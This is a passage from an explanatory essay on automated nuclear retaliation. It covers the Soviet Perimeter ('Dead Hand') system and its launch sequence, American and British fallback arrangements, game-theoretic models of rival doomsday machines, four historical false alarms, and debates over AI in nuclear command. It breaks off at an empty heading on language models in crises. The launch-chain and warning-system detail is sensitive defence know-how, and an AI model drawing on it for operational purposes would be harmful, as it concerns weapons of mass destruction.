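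Fear of accidents doesn't explain it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that such fear might encourage a country to back down, but the accidents they asked about could happen even if NATO respected the line. Someone deciding whether to cross the line should consider the extra risk of crossing it. On average, the MPs put this at 12.2 points (38.5 − 26.3) when Putin controlled the weapons and 10.9 points (39.1 − 28.2) when the computer did, so automation made crossing the line slightly less dangerous relative to respecting it.

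The first public survey has the same problem. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and about 13 if it didn't, so it gave people no additional reason to hold back. Someone might still want to end the crisis altogether so that Russia would switch the machine off, but Putin's threat included no such promise.

### What respondents already knew

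Strangelove's machine would retaliate for a nuclear attack, whereas Putin's would use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest. People have more reason to doubt a human's threat of first use, because carrying it out would mean answering a non-nuclear act with nuclear weapons and inviting a nuclear reply. A machine can therefore do more to make that threat believable. Automation might add less to a threat to retaliate, unless the attacker hopes to kill everyone who could give the order. Schwartz and Horowitz leave such cases to future research.

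The survey also differs from a real crisis because nobody would have died if the respondents had chosen badly. Few of the MPs would take part in the real decision, and those who did would have advisers, allies and classified reports. They might also have days to change their minds.

The most important limit is that respondents did not have to decide whether to believe in the machine. They were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which settled the first two items on the attacker's list. The first survey also told them that the computer would make the final decision, which nearly settled the third. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare two strong threats, so their results measure how much a machine frightens people who already accept that it exists.

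*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* argues that a claim might work even if opponents saw only a reasonable chance that it was true. That may be so, but the study didn't vary how believable the claim was. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, a claim that people thought 25 per cent likely to be true would raise the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 3 percentage points instead of 12.

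## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after the leaders are dead

The Soviet Union built something close to the machine in those surveys. Perimeter is a system for ordering a nuclear counter-attack after a first strike has killed the country's leaders. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* dates its approval to 1974 and its deployment to 1985. Russia still has the system, which was nicknamed *Mertvaya Ruka*, the Dead Hand.

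The people who worked on Perimeter mostly agree about the hardware, but they disagree about whether a person or a computer would give the final order, and so about how closely the system resembles the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*.

### From activation to launch

Much of what outsiders know about the mechanism comes from two Americans who interviewed people involved in it. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, gave an early account in a New York Times article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) drew on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build the system. Together they give this sequence.

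1. In a crisis, the high command switches the system on. According to Blair, the General Staff, which runs the armed forces, does this by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors monitor ground tremors, radiation and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they register an explosion, the equipment tests its links to the General Staff. If the links work and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because somebody who can give orders is presumably still alive.
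4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a protected bunker, bypassing all the usual layers of command.
5. The launch order goes out through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads.
6. The command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. The surviving missiles then fire. In Blair's account, their local crews don't have to do anything.

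Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the first step in more detail. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leaders issued a "preliminary command", probably after a conference call between the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. This command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post confirmed nuclear explosions and lost both the leadership and the central command post. Because the preliminary command did not itself launch any missiles, the leaders could issue it on fairly weak evidence.

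### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. About 40 minutes later, an SS-18, one of the largest Soviet missiles, left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded both launches, but Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, writes that they seemed ordinary and were soon forgotten.

Blair later explained that officers in a simulated war room in Leningrad had activated the radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to an SS-20 fitted out as a command rocket. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to the SS-18, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

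The test was good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence about who would make the decision in a war, because the General Staff started the exercise and nobody tested the sensors with a nuclear explosion near Moscow. A satellite would have detected the same two launches whether a computer or an officer had sent the order.

### Who gives the final order

Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. Yarynich told Thompson that after explosions and a loss of communications, "the people in this facility can—I would like to underline can—launch".

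Other witnesses talked to BDM, a contractor that interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. The interviews, published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), contradict each other.

| Witness | What he said | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | The system is in place, and sensors would launch the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. It is switched on only in a crisis. | He was responsible for the force's control systems. |
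| Vitalii Kataev, Communist Party defence official | It was operational by the early 1980s. Officials would activate it by hand, and sensors would then trigger it. | He worked in the department that oversaw the arms industry. |
| Viktor Surikov, missile engineer | The high command rejected the sensor trigger and nobody built it. | He and his staff had designed it. |
| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff adviser | The Soviets explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped. | He worked on strategy at the highest level. |
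| Valery Yarynich, retired colonel | Officers in the bunker may launch but don't have to. | He helped build the system. |
| Blair | It is almost fully automatic once activated. | He interviewed Russian designers and operators, and American officials corroborated key details. |

The oddest conflict is between Korobushin's account and Surikov's. Hines and colleagues record Surikov as saying that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had turned down the trigger on Korobushin's advice, yet Korobushin had told the interviewer that it existed. Korobushin may have opposed Surikov's design and accepted another. He may also have been exaggerating to an American visitor, or have meant only that the sensors and rockets worked, without mentioning the officers in between. The published version is a summary from notes, so readers can't check his exact words to decide between these explanations.

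Kataev's account supports Korobushin's less than the table suggests, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Danilevich was well placed to know about policy, since he directed the team that wrote the Soviet military's top-secret reference work on strategy, according to the National Security Archive. But he could have known that the high command opposed automatic launch without knowing exactly what engineers had installed in a bunker.

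Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that selective memory and the passage of time make such interviews less reliable. Documents from the period are therefore especially valuable. Podvig reports that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode for a "threatening period", but show that it had too little support among the leaders and that the system never operated in that mode. He adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the reserve post's operators had.

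*The Dead Hand* (2009), journalist David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War arms race, also describes three duty officers who would have to decide. His account isn't fully independent, since he relied heavily on Yarynich. But the documents, Danilevich and Surikov all support it, and by 2007 Blair himself was calling the system semi-automatic. Most likely, the final decision belonged to the officers.

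Blair's small team and Yarynich's duty officers may be the same people. If the machinery can't fire until somebody turns a key, that person can refuse, whatever his orders.

### Would the officers have launched?

Thompson suggested to Yarynich that any officer in that position would launch. The officer would be alone underground, with a checklist in front of him and good reason to think everyone he knew was dead. Yarynich replied that he couldn't say what he himself would do.

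Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* quotes two opposing views from Hoffman's book on whether the crew would launch. Hoffman thought that well-drilled crews would naturally push the button. Yarynich saw the crew as a "last layer of sanity", because launching would be pointless if half the globe was already gone. Hoffman also describes an accidental alert to Soviet forces, in which all but one of the officers either did nothing or called headquarters to check. This is some evidence for Yarynich's view, though the officers in the bunker would have no headquarters to call.

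The command rockets were partly meant to get around such hesitation. They fired the missiles directly, so a launch did not depend on hundreds of officers in the missile fields obeying orders, and they left the decision to a handful of people.

Deterrence can work even if those people are unreliable. If any one of the three could block the launch, and each independently refused half the time, the chance of retaliation would be 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. That is well above the 4.8 per cent that was enough to deter the attacker in the earlier game. Replacing the officers with a computer would add little deterrence unless the attacker had a great deal to win, and it would remove the people most likely to notice a false trigger.

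Soviet commanders apparently thought the same. Yarynich said that engineers had designed several systems before 1985 that needed no human involvement, and that the high command had rejected them all. According to Hoffman, the people who looked at the blueprint for a fully automatic machine thought it was crazy.

### Is it a doomsday machine?

Thompson and Blair both call Perimeter a doomsday machine, but it meets the definition only in part.

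Perimeter has no bombs of its own. It would fire whatever missiles had survived the first strike at targets in the United States, whereas Kahn's device and the one in the film would kill everyone. In Kahn's terms, it is closer to the Homicide Pact Machine, except that it also relies on a few officers. The damage could still be enormous, because smoke and fallout from even a fraction of the Soviet warheads would spread beyond one country. According to Beudot, the Soviet Union had 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers in 1985, with between 6,420 and 6,840 warheads.

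Perimeter automatically detects explosions, checks for contact with headquarters and fires the missiles. People switch the system on, and the better evidence suggests that they also decide whether to launch. Blair's name for the activating message, "fail deadly", fits reasonably well because losing contact with headquarters moves the system closer to an attack, although lost contact is not enough without explosions.

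The leaders can switch Perimeter off as long as they are alive and can reach it. After that, the crew can still decline to launch. The system becomes impossible to stop only when the command rockets fly, because the missiles those rockets fire have no known destruct command. The machine in Dr. Strangelove becomes impossible to stop when its owners arm it, before anyone has attacked.

Perimeter is vulnerable to a failure in which the off-switch works but nobody can reach it. Its equipment could not distinguish dead leaders from living ones in Moscow whose lines had been cut. Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact helps, but one accidental nuclear explosion near the capital could shake the sensors and cut the cables. When the interviewer asked Korobushin about earthquakes, he answered that the system wasn't on. Keeping it off reduces the time in which it can go wrong. If leaders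 activated it for two weeks a year, it would be exposed for about 4 per cent of the time. But everyone would be readiest to believe in an attack during those two weeks, and Blair wrote that the risk of an accident clearly rises in a crisis.

### Why the Soviets built it

The usual explanation for Perimeter is that Soviet leaders feared a decapitating strike. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman said that this fear began in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Thompson reports that once the missiles arrived in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and being hit.

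The government approved Perimeter in 1974, years before the Pershings, Ronald Reagan's presidency or his plan for missile defence in space. Those events can't explain why the Soviets started the project, though they may explain why they finished it. Podvig's history offers a better reason. In the late 1960s, a commission set up to settle a dispute between missile designers recommended that the country plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. That required hardened silos and a way to get an order to them after the attack.

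The leaders' condition may have added to the worry. In a 1972 exercise, according to a general who was there, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to push a button, and checked that it was only an exercise. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country during the 1984 test, spent much of his time in hospital.

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, gave Thompson a different explanation. They said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A general or politician who saw a doubtful warning on the radar could switch the system on and wait, knowing that if the attack was real and killed him, somebody would still retaliate. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

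The logic is sound. Let q be the chance that a warning is real, and s the chance that the country could still retaliate if the leader waited and the missiles arrived. Suppose that he thinks starting a war by mistake is exactly as bad as failing to answer a real attack. Launching at once is then the better choice for him only if

q × (1 − s) > 1 − q

If he thinks retaliation has a 20 per cent chance of surviving the attack, he launches when he is more than 56 per cent sure the warning is real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 per cent, he has to be 91 per cent sure. A leader who thought a mistaken war ten times worse would want 93 per cent certainty even without Perimeter, so Perimeter would affect his decision less.

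It is harder to establish that this was the original purpose. The two men were talking a quarter of a century later, and people who have built something frightening may well prefer a more reassuring account of why they built it. How much restraint was needed also depends on when the Soviet Union planned to launch. Korobushin said that his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. If so, Perimeter gave impatient leaders a valuable reason to wait. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never relied on launching on warning and would have waited for explosions on its own soil. Perimeter's purpose would then have been to ensure that it could still retaliate after waiting.

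The two motives are compatible, because protection against decapitation allows a leader to wait. But they lead to different conclusions about whom the system was meant to influence, and therefore about whether anyone needed to announce it.

### Why they kept quiet about it

George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, who negotiated arms control for the Soviets while they were building it.

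In an NPR interview carried on the KPBS website, Thompson gave three reasons for the silence: the Soviet military was secretive about everything, the Americans might have found a way to trick or destroy the system, and the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders rather than American ones. The interviewer found the third reason hard to believe, because the Americans had advertised their own missile defence plan as a deterrent.

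He had a point, because a system for calming Soviet leaders works whether or not the enemy knows about it, so keeping it secret would have done little harm. But the system would have calmed them just as well if they had announced it, and the announcement might also have deterred an attack. The third reason therefore doesn't explain why the Soviets wanted secrecy, so one of the other two must.

The documents that Podvig describes also show that supporters of the proposed automatic mode had considered deterrence. They planned to notify the adversary when it was switched on. The Soviets in Dr. Strangelove also planned to announce their machine, but it was already dangerous before they did. Podvig doubts that Washington would have believed Moscow's explanation of Soviet nuclear procedures. Many Americans had dismissed the Soviet pledge in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

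By 2009 Yarynich wanted Russia to talk about Perimeter openly, so that it might deter future enemies.

### American and British answers

The United States also worried about decapitation, but relied more on people. Blair wrote that American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were nearly the same as Perimeter's. This arrangement, known as predelegation, existed in various forms from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

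Predelegation can be as inflexible as a machine. Until October 1968, the Furtherance instructions, which covered an attack in which the president had died or disappeared, called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China. They applied even if only one of the two had attacked, or if the attack was an accident. President Johnson then approved changes that allowed a more limited response.

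American predelegation gave senior officers standing authority, which they might misuse even outside a crisis. Perimeter gave authority to a small crew of uncertain rank only for the length of a crisis, and used sensors to check that the conditions for using it had been met. Thompson notes that the person on duty might be a minister or a 25-year-old just out of the military academy.

The United States also had command rockets. The Emergency Rocket Communications System put radio transmitters on a few Minuteman missiles, which could broadcast a recorded launch order to bombers, submarines and missile crews. The system had no sensors and could not launch weapons itself. The Air Force retired it in 1991. Thompson writes that the Americans never combined their rockets and sensors into a single system because they feared accidents.

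The Americans kept a command aircraft, called Looking Glass, in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990. Its crew could send launch orders to the missile silos if an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground. Thompson calls this stabilising because the Americans told the Soviets about it. But when Korobushin was asked why the Soviets had feared an American attack in the early 1980s, one reason he gave was the American flying command centres. A backup that protects a country against a first strike is also useful if that country plans to strike first and survive the reply.

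Britain prepares for the loss of its leaders with handwritten letters. Each new prime minister writes the same instructions to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, and each submarine carries its copy in a safe. The commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. One of the tests is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. By most accounts, the prime minister's options include telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

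No sensor triggers a letter of last resort, and the prime minister can rewrite it at any time before an attack. After the attack, nobody with the authority to change it is left. The prime minister also has to write it without the facts that, as David Lewis pointed out, a leader could learn only after the attack. The letter can avoid this problem by telling the commander, who might know more, to use his own judgement.

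The letters' existence is public, but only the prime minister knows what they say, which is nearly the reverse of the Soviet arrangement. Because an enemy can't rule out retaliation, a prime minister who finds it abhorrent can forbid it without weakening the deterrent, as long as nobody finds out.

### The case for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own dead hand. They wrote that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were reducing the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and give the order. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence that could do all this fast enough, using responses decided in advance. They expected comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*. In 2024 they returned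 to the subject in "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

They have identified a real problem. If a missile can arrive before the president has finished a briefing, a procedure that depends on the president may fail, and an enemy who knew this might be tempted to attack.

Perimeter is a poor precedent for their solution, though. It was useful because it gave leaders more time to decide, and it acted only after nuclear weapons had exploded. A computer that chose a response while the missiles were still in flight would be much closer to the designs the Soviet high command rejected. It could rely only on warning satellites and radars, which are easier to fool than instruments that detect an actual explosion.

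American submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate days later, but they would still need someone to order them to fire. The United States can solve that problem with airborne command posts and a clear line of succession, or with something like the British letters. None of these requires a machine to judge whether a war has started.

An American dead hand that learned from data would also have to learn about nuclear war from simulations, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

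Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was asking for more AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces. When asked about the 2019 article, he said his immediate answer was no.

### What is known about Perimeter today

Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter exists but have said little about how it works. In 2011 General Sergey Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that it was on combat duty. He described it as a way to get a launch order to missiles that other signals couldn't reach. That description fits the command rockets and doesn't imply that a computer decides whether to launch.

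Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the missile forces, warned in 2018 that Perimeter might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning medium-range missiles in Europe. Perimeter can launch only the missiles that survive a first strike, and a strike by missiles based nearby could leave few of them. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand while trading insults with Donald Trump on social media. On 1 August Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response. Medvedev is a senior official, but his post was a taunt and contained no information about whether the system was switched on or had changed.

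Some press accounts and popular histories, such as Beudot's, describe Perimeter as constantly collecting data and permanently ready to retaliate. But Korobushin, Kataev and Yarynich all said that somebody has to activate it first. Thompson told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) that the system was still in place but on a lower level of alert. Yarynich said that engineers kept upgrading it, and he wasn't sure whether the crew still had a button or now used a key. As of 2026, outsiders still depend mainly on retired officers like him and on documents from the 1980s for information about the system.

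Published Russian doctrine has changed more visibly. The 2020 version allows nuclear use when there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig takes this as a clear sign that Russia could fire on warning alone, though he thinks the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain. He expects the basic procedures to have changed little, because Russia's geography still gives its radars little time. If he is wrong and Russian leaders now plan to fire before anything has exploded, they have given up the delay that Yarynich considered Perimeter's main benefit.

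## What happens when both sides automate retaliation

Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine was meant to enforce a published list of things the Soviets must not do, and he expected them to quickly build their own machine with a conflicting list. The worst conflict would be over the machines themselves, because a government that relied on one would have every reason to forbid its rival to build another. If both lists included that rule, each machine would violate the other side's list, and the world would end as soon as the second machine was running.

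Less extreme rules can conflict too. In 1960 the Americans might have forbidden the Soviets to close the roads into West Berlin, while the Soviets forbade Western troops to use them. Governments can live with incompatible claims for decades because neither enforces its own to the letter, but that isn't possible when computers on both sides enforce every rule.

A machine that retaliates only for a nuclear attack on its owner's territory causes no such conflict. Both governments can own one without triggering the other's, which is roughly the arrangement in Kahn's Homicide Pact. The acts that trigger each machine therefore matter more than the number of machines.

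### The race to commit first

Suppose two governments, A and B, claim the same island. Each can either hold back or arm a machine that will destroy both countries unless its owner gets the island. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| A commits | +10, −10 | −1,000, −1,000 |

This is the game of chicken again. If the governments choose at the same time, a government gains by committing only if its rival is less than 1 per cent likely to commit as well. If one commits and the other gives way, neither would want to change its choice alone. But each government prefers to be the one that commits, and if both do, they destroy each other.

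The race has a stable outcome if one side clearly finishes first and the other finds out in time. The slower government then loses 10 by holding back and 1,000 by committing, so it gives up the island. Everything depends on how fast the news travels. Suppose each machine will be ready at a random moment in the same year, and each government arms its own unless it has already heard about the other's. If the news takes a fraction d of the year to arrive, then

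chance that both arm = 1 − (1 − d)²

The chance is 16 per cent with a delay of a month, about 4 per cent with a week and 0.5 per cent with a day. The few days' delay in *Dr. Strangelove* would have carried this sort of risk if the Americans had really been building a machine too.

A government could avoid the collision by announcing its machine before arming it, but this gives the rival time to rush its own machine into service or to attack while the first is still harmless. Nobody would start a nuclear war to avoid a loss of 10, but Kahn's list covered everything the Soviets might want to do. The side that lost the race would therefore be accepting an open-ended set of orders, and it might see an attack as its last chance to refuse.

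If both machines retaliate only for nuclear attacks, finishing first doesn't win either government an island, so neither has a reason to rush and both can take time to test the sensors. This is the most stable version of the race, but either machine can still make a mistake.

### Two machines, two chances of a mistake

Suppose each side's machine misfires with probability 0.1 per cent a year. The misfire sends missiles at the other country, whose machine correctly detects nuclear explosions and fires back. Both countries survive 50 years only if neither machine makes a mistake in any of them:

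0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The chance of destruction is therefore about 9.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for one machine. The second machine works as designed when it fires back, because the attack it detects is real.

Neither country can solve this by improving only its own machine. If one side makes its machine ten times as reliable, the joint risk falls only to 5.4 per cent, because the other machine is no more reliable than before. The joint risk would fall below 1 per cent only if each machine misfired no more than about once in 10,000 years. Even a purely selfish government would therefore have good reason to help its enemy's engineers find bugs, although the enemy might not want to reveal its program.

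These figures treat the two machines as independent until one of them fires. Real warning systems watch each other. When one country puts its bombers on alert or sends its submarines to sea, the other's sensors pick up more activity, and its commanders lower the amount of evidence they need. Suppose both sides spend two weeks a year on alert, and the error rate during those weeks is 50 times the normal one. Each machine's yearly risk is then

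(50/52) × 0.1% + (2/52) × 5% ≈ 0.29%

Two-thirds of that risk falls in the two weeks of alert.

| Arrangement | Chance of destruction over 50 years |
|---|---|
| One machine | 4.9% |
| Two machines, either of which sets off the other | 9.5% |
| The same two, one of them ten times as reliable | 5.4% |
| The same two, with two weeks of alert a year | 25% |
| Nine linked machines, one for each nuclear-armed country | 36% |

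One side's alerts can also trigger the other's. If each alert measure by either side leads the other to take k more on average, one mistaken alert produces a total of 1 + k + k² + … measures. For k below 1, this equals 1/(1 − k), or two measures when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. At k = 1 the total grows without limit. The political scientist Paul Bracken warned in 1983 that American and Soviet warning systems had become so closely linked that each side's precautions could set off the other's. People keep k down by deciding that some enemy moves aren't worth answering, but a computer with a fixed rule answers every move that meets the rule.

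### Four false alarms

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, argues in "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, April–May 2026) that people have repeatedly saved the world by departing from procedure. The Russian-language outlet RTVI quotes the article at length.

On 5 October 1960, a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, of a Soviet missile attack. The reported certainty was 99.9 per cent. The radar was new, and it had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway. According to Orlando, the station corrected its report before NORAD told the president. Officers at NORAD had another reason to doubt the warning, because Khrushchev was in New York that week for a United Nations meeting.

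The 99.9 per cent figure was not the probability of an attack. Suppose the radar gives a false warning of that strength once every ten years, and a real attack comes once a century. Each century would then bring ten false warnings and one real one, so an officer who sees a warning should put the chance of an attack at about 9 per cent. A computer programmed to fire at 99.9 per cent would probably destroy the world over a false warning within a decade or two.

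On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers called the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

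The screens showed missiles again on 3 June 1980. This time the numbers kept changing, and different headquarters saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines while the duty officers again checked the sensor data and found no sign of an attack. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. The communications equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the 0s with 2s.

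On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system showed five American Minuteman missiles, about 20 minutes away. His instructions were to pass the warning up. Petrov reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles, and by most accounts he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false alarm.

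Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had followed procedure. Podvig's history suggests otherwise, because if Soviet leaders really meant to wait for explosions on their own soil, they would have waited 20 minutes and found none.

What an automatic system would have done depends on its rule.

| Alarm | Rule: fire on a strong warning | Rule: two different kinds of sensor must agree | Rule: wait for nuclear explosions |
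|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, the Moon | Fires | Can't work, because only radar was available | Doesn't fire |
| 1979, test data | Fires if it reads the same data as the screens | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| 1980, faulty chip | Probably fires | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| 1983, sunlit clouds | Fires if five missiles are enough | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

An engineer could program Petrov's reasoning into a machine by telling it to ignore small attacks. That machine would have dismissed the false alarm of 1983 but not the one in 1979, when the screens showed the huge attack that Petrov thought a real enemy would launch. The officers in 1960, 1979 and 1980 relied on other clues, such as Khrushchev's travel plans and inconsistent numbers. Engineers can easily turn each clue into a rule afterwards, but it is harder to list in advance the clues that will matter next time.

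Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree works much better, and the American system uses a version of this rule. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 rule-book for US missile warning, which later rules may have replaced. A satellite detects the heat of a launch, and a radar, which works on a different physical principle, then has to confirm it. The instruction states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated" even with this check. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because taking cover unnecessarily does soldiers little harm. The United States also has separate satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, so officers can confirm that an attack has begun.

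Waiting for explosions would have prevented disaster in all four cases, and both Kahn's five-bomb threshold and Perimeter's sensors work this way. But explosion sensors can be wrong too. According to Alan Phillips, a Canadian doctor who compiled a list of nuclear mishaps, bomb alarms in two American cities falsely showed nuclear explosions during the major blackout of November 1965. Waiting also means being hit first, so it suits only a country whose weapons can survive a first strike.

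Most false alarms are not widely known. A report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater in October 1980 counted 147 false indications in 18 months, or 98 a year, that were serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks. A machine facing alarms at that rate could misjudge no more than one in 98,000 if its chance of misfiring were to stay at 0.1 per cent a year.

The officers' record is less impressive than it looks, though. If they had only an 80 per cent chance of stopping each of the four big alarms, they would still have stopped all four 41 per cent of the time. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because a failure would have left few historians to study it.

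### Does automation buy time or use it up?

A leader who fears an attack has to compare striking first with waiting. Let q be the chance that the enemy is about to strike. If striking first would cost him F and being struck first would cost him S, he strikes when

F < q × S

With F at 600 and S at 1,000, he strikes if he is more than 60 per cent sure. If both sides are certain to retaliate whatever happens, striking first no longer saves him much, so F rises to, say, 980, and he has to be 98 per cent sure. The best argument for automating retaliation is that it could make both sides need this much more certainty before striking, as Yarynich said Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders.

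Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green accepted part of this argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They thought automation, used well, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. They also expected the riskiest uses to attract countries that doubted their ability to retaliate. Those countries may well have the fewest satellites and the oldest radars, which would make their automated systems the most prone to error.

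Horowitz has since written with Schwartz about the coercive uses of such machines. They recommend that countries modernise their forces to protect their ability to retaliate, because a government that doesn't fear decapitation has less reason to automate. Submarines that can survive an attack, and officers who can reach them, raise F in the inequality just as well as a computer would. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview with two former American officials, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. If that is right, the two countries would have different reasons to automate, and one might do so while the other held back.

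AI could also reduce false alarms without playing any part in the launch decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect when a sensor is behaving oddly. A tool like that might have detected the faulty chip in 1980.

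People check a machine's output less when they trust it, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose officers face 98 false alarms a year and accept one in 10,000 as real, which gives a yearly risk of about 1 per cent. New software then removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the officers come to rely on it and accept one in 500 of the rest. The yearly risk doubles to about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why reducing false alarms doesn't guarantee a lower risk of war.

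Others worry most about speed. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) argues that AI will leave less time for judgment and that commanders may get machine-generated lists of options that leave no room for a more creative solution. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October, makes a similar case about existing systems. It argues that they could cause a war without firing any weapons, by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation, and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) likewise argues that the fear of AI launching weapons draws attention away from more realistic threats.

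One of those threats directly affects the inequality. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American plans to stop enemy missiles "left of launch", meaning before they take off, by hacking, sabotage or air strikes, with AI helping to find them. A country that can do this has a lower F, because its first strike would leave the rival less to hit back with. The rival knows this and has more reason to fire early or to automate, so AI may create the insecurity that automatic retaliation is supposed to reduce.

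Hacking is a greater danger when both sides have automated retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz note, an outsider could try to start a war between two of his enemies. If either machine can set off the other, he only has to fool the weaker one. They also point out that Perimeter followed fixed rules that its engineers could read, whereas even the owners of a system that learned from data might not understand how it works.

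The stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 is an example of automation going wrong. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and hundreds of billions of dollars of market value disappeared within minutes. A five-second pause in one important futures market helped end the crash by giving buyers time to return. Kimball wants something similar in nuclear command systems, an automated "firebreak" that blocks any AI-enabled action leading toward nuclear use. A firebreak is an off-switch that works by default, so a government that had automated its weapons to make a threat believable would not want one. The comparison is also limited because the stock market recovered most of its losses the same day, while a nuclear strike cannot be undone.

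Orlando concludes that AI can help with intelligence and analysis but should never decide to launch. He accepts that in some regions leaders may have as little as three minutes, and that a dead hand offers certainty. But he thinks deterrence also depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider, all of which need people. Some of his evidence is already dated, including GPT-4's inability to explain its reasoning and computers' trouble with CAPTCHA tests. The lack of real nuclear wars to learn from is a more lasting problem.

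Nobody can be sure that a ban on automatic launch would hold, yet Orlando thinks this uncertainty strengthens deterrence, because an attacker is less likely to strike if he suspects that a machine will retaliate. He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader gains by seeming irrational. This may work in peacetime, but in a crisis a government that suspects its rival has such a machine may also fear a misfire and put its own forces on alert.

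### Language models in simulated crises

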